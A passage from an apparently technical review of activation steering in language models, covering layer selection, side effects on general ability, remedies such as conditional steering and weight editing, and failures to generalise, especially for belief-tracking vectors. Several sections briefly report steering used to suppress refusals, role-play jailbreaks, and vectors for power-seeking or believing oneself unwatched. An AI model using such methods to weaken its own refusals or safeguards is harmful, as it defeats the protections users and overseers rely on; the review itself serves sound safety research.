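Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four. Those results come from a variant that first scales every difference to length one, and its biggest gains are all in Qwen2.5-3B. The main version won seven, tied one and lost seven. The variant's better record fits poorly with their explanation, which criticises LayerNavigator for ignoring the size of the differences, because the variant also ignores it.

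The score takes little compute, since 700 pairs require about 245,000 distances per layer and no steered runs. Nelwan and Wicaksono's method did better in the same experiments, averaging 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, but it took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4.

The persona questions do not test social reasoning, and their format splits the points into two groups because the target answer is "Yes" in some pairs and "No" in others. Removing this split did not change TopoSteer's top five layers in the task that Nguyen and colleagues plot. BigToM's lettered options could create a similar split, so the same check would be worthwhile there.

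### Changing layers while the model writes

*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers repeatedly during a reply. It steers several personas at once, such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and is designed to keep their vectors from interfering with one another.

At each new token, SYNC measures the cosine similarity between every layer's activation and every persona's vector. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. SYNC averages the similarity over the last 32 tokens and subtracts its average since the start of the prompt. Writing s(p, l) for the result for persona p at layer l, the method then calculates

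margin(p, l) = s(p, l) − average of s(q, l) over the other personas q

A large margin means the activations have recently moved more towards one persona than towards the others. SYNC assigns layers to personas in order of margin, largest first, and gives each persona its own layer. Before this process starts, while the model reads the prompt, SYNC adds the average of all the vectors at every layer.

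The experiments covered 28 combinations of seven personas, two ways of making the vectors, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B. A judge model rated the replies, and steerability was again the slope of the score against steering strength. SYNC had the highest slope in 21 combinations, and it had a higher slope in 22 when compared only with a method that gives each persona a fixed layer.

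Wicaksana and colleagues also tested a version of SYNC that kept its treatment of the prompt but used fixed layers while writing the reply. On the four AI-risk personas, this version achieved most of SYNC's improvement over ordinary fixed layers. Changing layers during the reply added a statistically significant gain in steerability in only one of four combinations of model and vector type.

The fixed layers may also have been poor ones. Wicaksana and colleagues picked them using a validation test, which gave layer 0 for three of Mistral's four AI-risk personas. They then moved two of these three to nearby layers so that none would overlap. For one persona in Llama, the test gave layer 5 with one kind of vector and layer 31 with the other.

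SYNC did not have the highest slope in any of the four combinations for sycophancy, the only persona that concerned how the model treats the person it is talking to. In Mistral with averaged vectors, SYNC's slope was −0.014, compared with 0.299 for a fixed layer.

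## Side effects on general ability

Even at a well-chosen layer, a steering vector enters the same residual stream that the model uses for arithmetic, facts and grammar. Researchers often check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, though several of the experiments on social reasoning checked even less. MMLU misses many side effects. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scores stayed almost flat while steering made the text incoherent or changed how often the model helped with harmful requests.

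### How a vector does damage

An ordinary steering vector acts on every prompt. A vector built to help with social reasoning questions, such as the one about Noor's milk, also acts when the next user asks for 17 × 24. The model didn't need help with multiplication, so the vector can do little except interfere.

A vector can also push on something else that the model uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutoring model represents warmth along v = (1, 0) and readiness to accept a student's answer along u = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, but they are not at right angles, because

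v·u = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Adding v with α = 2 raises warmth by 2 and readiness to accept answers by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The tutor becomes kinder and also worse at catching mistakes. The experimenter can remove the overlap by subtracting the part of v that lies along u:

v′ = v − (v·u)u = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This v′ is at right angles to u, but each unit of α now adds only 0.64 to warmth. Raising warmth by the full 2 again takes an α of about 3.1, which moves the state a distance of 2.5 instead of 2.

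Moving activations a long way can itself harm a model's general ability. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training leaves a model's activations concentrated in certain regions, and that the rest of the model works properly only on states near them. Only a large steering step takes the activations far from these regions. The paper models the damage with a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the state moves further in either direction. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why text breaks down at high α with so many different vectors.

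The side effects of steering are only loosely related to the angle between two behaviours' directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and had a judge model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Each vector changed roughly 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

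Similarity between the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The dot product v·u is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this difference. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. A vector for empathy or tutoring style could easily change how elaborate replies are as well.

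### Persona vectors and the flat MMLU score

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors to control traits such as sycophancy, malice and hallucination, the habit of making things up. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method and tested it over a wider range of strengths. It works as follows:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it.
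2. Ask the model 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. Average the activations over all the tokens of each reply, and subtract the mean for the discouraging prompts from the mean for the others.
4. Try the vector at every fourth layer and keep the layer where it works best.
5. Have a judge model score new replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

Izawa and colleagues steered six traits in both directions, for most traits at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the steering strength rose, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even where the replies had stopped making sense. Scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. Coherence fell fastest when the vector pushed towards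 an extreme trait and away from the model's normal way of writing.

The MMLU score probably stayed flat largely because of the test's format. Each answer is a single letter, and Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, so the model read each question without steering and the vector had almost no text to affect. In a 200-word reply, the vector acts at every token, and the model has to continue from text that steering has already degraded.

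Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, did find a substantial loss on MMLU when they subtracted the hallucination vector after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 new facts, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. This raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Hallucination is the one trait for which Izawa and colleagues' MMLU scores also changed. Chen and Arditi's intervention was much bigger, because they steered every layer instead of one.

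Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Although the vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, it reduces how much the weights shift towards that trait during training. Training changes the weights only in ways that help the model fit the data. If the data would normally push the model towards invention, and the vector already supplies that push, the weights need to change less. Removing the vector afterwards removes its push. This version reduced hallucination to the same level while keeping 79% accuracy on the new facts, and MMLU scores did not fall at any strength tested.

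A steady MMLU score doesn't show that a model is otherwise unchanged. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tracked MMLU alongside HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 3 across separate training runs. The HarmBench columns below are for the hallucination vector, while the MMLU ranges also include runs with a sycophancy vector.

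| Model | MMLU, all runs | Harmful compliance at strength 0 | At strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.0–62.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.6–70.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.7–76.2% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any one series of steering strengths. Harmful compliance fell much more than hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in every model. Much of that drop in compliance may come from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. With the sycophancy vector, compliance on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests, rose from 42% to 59% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

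### Eighteen datasets at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for unintended changes more systematically. They applied five steering methods, including CAA, to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The vectors were meant to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and the researchers tested each steered model on 18 datasets. They summarise the changes outside the target area as

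Entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

where y and y′ are the scores on one of the n other datasets before and after steering. Squaring prevents gains from cancelling losses and gives large changes more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, the average change is 5 points but the entanglement is 10.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in what Siu and colleagues call social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% in the other two models. The worst drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model.

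The result for reasoning is only partly reassuring, because the main tests were short questions with fixed answers, like those in MMLU. Siu and colleagues had also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination often produced more than twice as much entanglement.

This pattern complicates social steering because the behaviours most likely to change are close to the ones the experimenter wants to improve. But none of the vectors in this benchmark targeted beliefs, generosity or empathy, so it does not measure how much damage those vectors do.

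The damage also depends on the steering strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured side effects across a range of strengths in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found that they generally grew with the intended effect. In Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean, which averages activation differences as CAA does, raised the expression of a target concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the replies' relevance by 0.27 and their fluency by 0.26.

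A trained method that varies the steering strength from token to token did better, gaining 1.31 points while losing 0.48 in relevance and 0.07 in fluency. Steering therefore doesn't have to cause a large loss of fluency, but most of the social experiments used simple averaged vectors, the kind that did worse.

### A conversational feature that helped with arithmetic

Side effects can also be beneficial. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors improved scores they were not meant to affect, and that reversing those vectors removed or reversed the gains. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain.

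Some researchers argue that models trained to reason at length do better partly because their reasoning resembles a debate among several people. To test this, they searched DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B for a sparse autoencoder feature linked to conversation. They chose one at layer 15 that activates on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or sudden realisation. About 66% of its activations occurred in conversational text.

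They added this feature's direction at every token while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% without steering to 54.8% at a strength of 10, and fell to 23.8% at −10. Randomly chosen features helped much less. Among these, accuracy was 4.2 points higher with conversational features than with features unrelated to conversation.

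The comparison with random features shows that the gain did not come from just disturbing the model, but whether conversation caused it is less clear. Steering also added about 5.8 verification steps per problem and made the model backtrack more often. People write "Oh!" or "Wait" when they spot a mistake, and continuing to try new combinations helps in Countdown. The feature may therefore have helped by making the model recheck its work, without simulating a debate.

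Based on a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute a little over a fifth of the gain to checking and similar strategies, and the rest to a direct effect. The gain was in arithmetic, so it doesn't show that a conversational feature helps a model understand other people. A vector that encourages a model to reconsider might also do harm when its first answer was right.

### What the remedies recover

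A steering vector that does harm on irrelevant prompts can be switched off for them. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) does this by adding a condition vector, which is used to detect a particular kind of prompt. As the model reads the prompt, the method compares the model's activations with the condition vector and steers only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. This single check determines whether the whole reply is steered.

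In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering suppressed refusal as well as unfiltered steering did, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It did worse on bias because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that the method often steered when it should not have.

Applying a belief vector only to prompts that meet a set condition could prevent it from affecting multiplication problems. This would help less in a conversation, where one message might require both social reasoning and factual knowledge, such as when someone mentions a bereavement and asks about inheritance tax.

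Another remedy limits how far the state can move. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction v, here of length one, that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. The method sets a floor τ for the state's position along v:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is below the floor τ, the method raises it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged. The experimenters set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded across many personas. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the method cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, and the models kept their overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. However, the experimenters chose the layers and the floor partly based on these same scores, so the models might show a loss on new tests.

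A poorly placed threshold can greatly reduce a model's general ability. Herbster and colleagues tested a threshold method on general benchmarks in Llama-3.3-70B. Compassion steering largely preserved the model's abilities, but honesty steering lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. Neutral tokens already fell on the wrong side of the honesty threshold, so the method kept correcting text that needed no correction.

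Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering fewer parts of the model. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found three attention heads in a single layer that strongly influenced persona. They then compared the highest average trait scores they could get by steering at each location while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the three heads gave a score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering at the usual place in the residual stream. Steering the heads gave the best score in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models. Most of the exceptions involved making Llama-3.1-8B more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

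Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to decide which weights to change, instead of adding it to the activations. For each attention head and each feed-forward neuron i, they calculate

gᵢ = cos(vᵢ, Wᵢμᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the component's output weights, μᵢ is its average input and vᵢ is the steering vector at that point in the model. A component that usually pushes along the steering direction has a positive gᵢ, and Steer2Edit strengthens it. A component that pushes the other way has a negative gᵢ, and Steer2Edit weakens it. If gᵢ is close to zero, the method leaves the component alone.

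The edit also depends on what the model is processing. With vᵢ scaled to length one, it changes the component's output by

λᵢ(kᵢ·h)vᵢ

where h is the current input, λᵢ sets the size and sign of the edit, and kᵢ is the input direction to which the component already responds along vᵢ. If a maths problem produces an input at right angles to kᵢ, the edit adds nothing. Ordinary steering would add αv regardless.

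Sun and colleagues compared methods at equal scores on unrelated tasks such as maths and programming. Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and by 9.8% on truthfulness, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison may favour their method, because they tuned its settings on validation data but always applied CAA a third of the way through the network. An edited model has the change built in, so a user can't turn it down for one conversation by lowering α. The experiments above include no published results on stories like Noor's for any of these three remedies for residual-stream steering (a condition, a few heads or edited weights).

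### What the social experiments checked

Few of the social experiments include standard tests of general ability. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) steered personality traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and found that scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, changed little. Both tests are multiple choice, so they could miss the breakdown in writing that Izawa and colleagues found. Herbster and colleagues also used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which score open-ended replies.

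| Experiment | Model | Check beyond the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bortoletto and colleagues, beliefs | Twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models | Control stories, but the scores repeat another column |
| Chulo and Joshi, beliefs | Gemma-3-4B | No true-belief stories |
| Li and colleagues, negotiation and persuasion | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | No test of general ability |
| Zhang and colleagues, altruism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three reasoning questions |
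| Sun and Zhang, altruism and forgiveness | Qwen2.5-7B | Loss of coherence at high strengths |
| Chebrolu and colleagues, emotional support | Llama-3.1-8B | Ratings of factual accuracy, which they dropped |
| *Activation-Space Personality Steering* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct | MMLU and ARC-Challenge |
| Herbster and colleagues, compassion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval |

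Three questions are enough to detect a collapse in general ability but too few to detect a modest loss. If steering turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net loss is 2 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the loss would be barely detectable. With 200 questions, the standard error is 2 points, as large as the loss.

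The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, from coding requests to angry complaints, because a side effect can appear only where the prompt gives it an opportunity. A trivia quiz won't show that a model has started flattering people. An adequate test of a social steering vector would include:

- the exact layer, strength and token positions behind the main result, with weaker and stronger settings and a random vector of the same length for comparison;
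- tasks close to the target, such as following where objects are in a story or, for a tutor, noticing a student's mistake;
- long written answers, including worked maths problems, scored for both correctness and coherence;
- refusal, sycophancy and moral judgement, which proved more fragile than reasoning in Siu and colleagues' benchmark.

Llama-2-13B-chat would be a good model to test first because its gain on Forward Belief came from a single setting, so every test could be run on the same steered model. The simplest test, asking what is in the pitcher instead of what Noor thinks is in it, might be the most informative, since tracking beliefs and tracking objects seem to share parts of a model.

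## Where steering fails to carry over

A steering vector can work on the examples an experimenter tested and still fail on a new story, wording, task or model. Subtracting the vector can also fail to reverse the effect of adding it. Researchers have measured all of these failures on other behaviours but have rarely looked for them in social reasoning.

### An average gain and the examples behind it

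Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects, but *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined individual examples. Tan and colleagues built CAA vectors for 40 behaviours, such as power-seeking and interest in science, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each multiple-choice question, they calculated the steerability, the slope that Gadgil and colleagues later used to compare layers. A slope of 2 means that each unit of α adds two points to the target answer's lead over the other answer. Every behaviour had some examples with a negative slope, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable, and for several behaviours these made up almost half of the test examples.

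An average can hide this completely. The table compares two imaginary vectors on 100 questions.

| | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 14 | 30 |
| Right answers broken | 0 | 16 |
| Reported gain | 14 points | 14 points |
| Standard error of the gain | 3.5 points | 6.6 points |

The two vectors would look identical in a paper that reports only accuracy, but the second changes 46 answers for a net gain of 14 correct answers, and that gain is less certain. Chulo and Joshi's steering of Gemma-3-4B falls between these cases, since about a quarter of the answers it changed had been right. An example can be anti-steerable even when its answer stays right. If steering lowers the probability of the right answer from 95% to 70%, the slope is negative but the answer doesn't change.

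In the invented example with Noor's milk, the vector adds one point to "oat" per unit of α, whichever story the model has read. If the target is the correct answer, steerability is 1 when Noor misses the swap and −1 when she sees it. A test with equal numbers of both stories would therefore have an average steerability of zero, and half of its examples would be anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked better when the target answer was option "B" than when it was "A", or better for "Yes" than for "No", even though they had balanced the options when building the vectors. These biases accounted for much of the variation between examples for some behaviours, but for others most of it remained unexplained. A poor choice of layer was probably not the reason either, because a new search on the behaviours that steered worst almost always led to the same layer.

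### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all examples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. They also found two warning signs in the contrast pairs used to build each vector.

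The first is how well the pairs agree. If δᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and v is the average of these differences, then

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(δᵢ, v)

Two pairs with differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the average (1, 0) and an agreement of 0.995. Two pairs with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average but an agreement of 0.45. CAA produces the same steering vector in both cases, but in the second case the vector is not close to either difference. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

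The second sign is whether the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the steering direction and calculated the discriminability index,

d′ = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the two groups and σ is the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies 31% of examples at d′ = 1 and 2% at d′ = 4. Vectors with a higher d′ were more reliable.

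The finding about agreement is in tension with TopoSteer, which picks the layer where the differences are most spread out. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at one layer while TopoSteer compares layers for one behaviour. Calculating both warning signs requires only the activations used to build the vector, so it would be easy to do for the BigToM vectors.

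More training data helps only up to a point. Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between random samples of 5 to 30 examples. With 200 to 500 examples, they were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99), but many still worked unreliably. Chebrolu and colleagues built the emotional-support vector they added to Llama-3.1-8B from as few as 11 examples of each kind, so a different set of that size might have produced a noticeably different vector.

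*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to describe a behaviour, which would explain why more examples don't help. Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) varies the strength instead of fixing it, but steering still failed on about a quarter of prompts at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 worked on almost all of them, but it produced incoherent or off-topic text.

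### Other wordings

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector built from plain questions still works when the prompt contains an instruction. For the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", for example, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans." They compared the transferred vector with one built for the new wording:

relative steerability = steerability of the transferred vector / steerability of the native vector

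A value of 1 means nothing is lost in the transfer. The vectors often transferred reasonably well, but on average they were less effective with the new prompts. The behaviours that were easiest to steer with the original prompts were mostly also the easiest to steer with the new ones (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat).

Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do. The tendency is weak, though, and in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Herbster and colleagues' compassion vector overcame an instruction to be dismissive.

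It is less clear how much the wording of the contrast pairs matters. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Some of the resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) concludes instead that results depend strongly on which activations go into the vector. It reports the best score over a grid of layers and strengths, and acknowledges that a single setting chosen in advance might do worse.

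For beliefs, most evidence on the effect of wording comes from probes, which generally became less accurate when Bortoletto and colleagues reworded the prompts. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports a more encouraging result from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A router, which selects whether the model answers with a belief or with the facts, was found using the word "believes" and also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". But these are close synonyms in very short texts, and the experiment swapped part of the model's state instead of adding a fixed vector.

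### Other tasks

A vector can appear to transfer because the new task is easy to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer, such as a hint in the prompt. The effect of steering depended mainly on the dataset a vector was applied to, rather than the dataset it came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a dataset of science questions, and vectors from every dataset worked there.

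*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* similarly found that, for six of seven target behaviours, the vector that most often moved answers in the right direction came from a different behaviour. The best vector for a model's awareness of being an AI was a corrigibility vector, even though the two behaviours' vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.42. If the vectors captured distinct behaviours, a behaviour's own vector should perform best for more than one of the seven, even though picking the best of many vectors will sometimes favour an unrelated one by chance.

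The effect of a style vector also depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors for writing in the second person or under headings lost much of their effect when models wrote summaries or emails, while the effect of a vector for tweet style grew. A steering strength chosen on one task may therefore be too weak or too strong on another.

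Given these results, a belief vector's gain on a new benchmark would mean little without two comparisons, one with a vector built on that benchmark and one with a vector for something unrelated. If the unrelated vector helped as much, the gain would have nothing to do with beliefs.

### Other models

An experimenter can't simply copy a vector from Llama to Qwen, because the two models have activations of different lengths and organise them differently. What can carry over is the method. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not include CAA, but studied three other methods:

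- *DoLa* compares the probabilities of the next token at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours tokens that gained the most in between.
- A *function vector* is the sum of what selected attention heads produce, on average, when the prompt contains worked examples of a task. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream on a prompt without examples.
- A *task vector* is the state of the model after reading a few worked examples. It replaces the state on a prompt without examples.

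On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the probability share of true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family on which DoLa was first tested. It had no effect in Llama 3 8B and lowered the share from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function and task vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. They measured how often a vector matched the accuracy the same model reached with five worked examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that passed each threshold.

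| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| At least 75% | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| At least 90% | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| 100% | 12 | 28 | 16 |

Even the better columns are optimistic, because for function vectors Da Silva and colleagues took the best setting from a large search. They tried every layer with eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, which makes 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. Almost half of the combinations still fell short of 90%. No feature of the models' architecture explained which ones failed, although task vectors worked decently in all seven of the larger models tested.

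*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports better results for function vectors. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering almost never lowered average accuracy, though it may have harmed individual examples. Results again differed widely between models. When the task was to name a word's category, steered accuracy was 0.085 for the base version of Llama and 0.902 for the base version of Gemma. Steering worked best on tasks where the model already had some success without it, which suggests that the vectors draw on existing abilities instead of adding new ones.

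Tan and colleagues, by contrast, describe steerability as mostly a property of the dataset, because the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77). But a rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would also be high if one model responded half as strongly to steering on every behaviour. They also tested multiple-choice questions about attitudes, where results may differ less between models than on word tasks.

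In the belief experiments, the combined direction from Zhu and colleagues helped Mistral-7B far more than DeepSeek-7B, a small example of the same problem.

### The opposite direction

In the invented example with Noor, subtracting the vector lowers the score for "oat" by exactly as much as adding it raises the score. Real models aren't linear, so one needs to separate two effects. If p(α) is the probability of the target behaviour at strength α, let

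b = [p(1) − p(−1)] / 2

c = [p(1) + p(−1)] / 2 − p(0)

Here b is the part that reverses when the vector's sign is flipped, and c is the part that stays the same. The figures below come from Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of Llama 2.

| Model and behaviour | p(−1) | p(0) | p(1) | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 13B, sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
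| 7B, sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

The part of the effect that reverses when the steering direction is reversed is much larger for corrigibility than for sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy effect is a drop that occurs in either direction, perhaps because any disturbance lowers the model's confidence in its usual answer.

This also shows a weakness of steerability as a measure. A straight line fitted to the three points has slope b, which is positive in every row, so a sycophancy vector would count as working even though adding it makes the model less sycophantic. Braun and colleagues instead compare the model steered at one strength with the unsteered model, which gives b + c and reveals the problem. Their share of examples steered the wrong way is therefore not quite the same quantity as the share Tan and colleagues report.

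Altruism steering in Qwen2.5-7B failed in a similar way, since strong negative steering eventually raised the model's offers. To show control over a behaviour, a paper should report the results of positive and negative steering separately, with the unsteered score between them.

### Belief vectors outside BigToM

No one appears to have published an experiment that builds a belief vector on one theory-of-mind benchmark and tests it on another. Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues applied directions from one BigToM task to another, and Chulo and Joshi used only one BigToM task. No one seems to have tested such a vector in open conversation either.

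Suitable benchmarks exist. *Jev-ToM* (2026) points out that they differ both in the evidence a character has and in the reasoning they require.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it differs from Noor's story |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Beliefs of people who leave and rejoin a group conversation | The absent person has missed information and may hold no outdated belief |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs, several levels deep | The model has to follow more than one point of view |
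| ToMBench | A wide range of social and cognitive tasks | Many questions involve skills other than tracking a false belief |

FANToM would be an especially useful test because its characters can miss part of a conversation and never form a belief about it. A vector that only favours the outdated answer can raise scores on BigToM's false-belief stories, but it is less likely to help in these cases.

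Researchers already test prompting and reasoning methods on several benchmarks. *PICTURE* (2026) uses 800 questions from BigToM, 1,000 from an older story benchmark called ToMi and 1,540 from FANToM. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) applies one method to Hi-ToM, BigToM and FANToM.

The nearest thing to a steering test on Hi-ToM comes from Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They wanted to know whether safety training affects social reasoning, so they removed the direction r that makes a model refuse harmful requests:

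x′ = x − (r·x)r

The researchers did this in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Across the three models, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 4.2 percentage points, and scores on two other theory-of-mind tests changed by less. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the intervention left theory of mind intact. That conclusion is a little too strong for Hi-ToM, because the p-value was 0.063 and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8.6 points to almost no change.

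Kim, Street and colleagues also computed a theory-of-mind direction in Llama-3-8B, but only to compare its angle with that of the refusal direction. They had a suitable vector for steering and a benchmark of nested beliefs, but did not test whether adding the vector changed the model's results on the benchmark.

The evidence for CoSToM, a trained method, has a similar gap. Li and colleagues say that it generalises across diverse social tasks, but they tested it only on negotiation and persuasion, and their limitations section leaves open whether it works in wider social settings. They also don't report whether an encoder trained on negotiation dialogues helps with persuasion.

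### Beliefs about beliefs

Steering may fail on questions about nested beliefs. Suppose Noor sees in a mirror that the oat milk in a pitcher has been swapped for almond milk, but her coworker doesn't notice that she saw. Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk, while the coworker thinks she believes it holds oat milk. A vector that pushes the model towards Noor's own belief would lead it to answer incorrectly when asked what the coworker thinks she believes.

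Preliminary results in *Belief–Reality Separation* suggest that models use partly separate mechanisms to answer questions about simple and nested beliefs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both kinds of belief shared the slot that stores a belief's content. A set of directions that controlled simple beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on nested ones, and the set for nested beliefs had its full effect on simple ones. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, however, simple and nested beliefs had separate routers, and neither router affected the other kind of belief.

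A steering vector that pushes the router towards the character's belief should fail on nested questions. One that changes the stored content should affect both nested and non-nested questions, but it would also encode a particular answer, so it would be of little use on a new story. These predictions are based on swapping activations in two models, and nobody has tested them by adding a vector.

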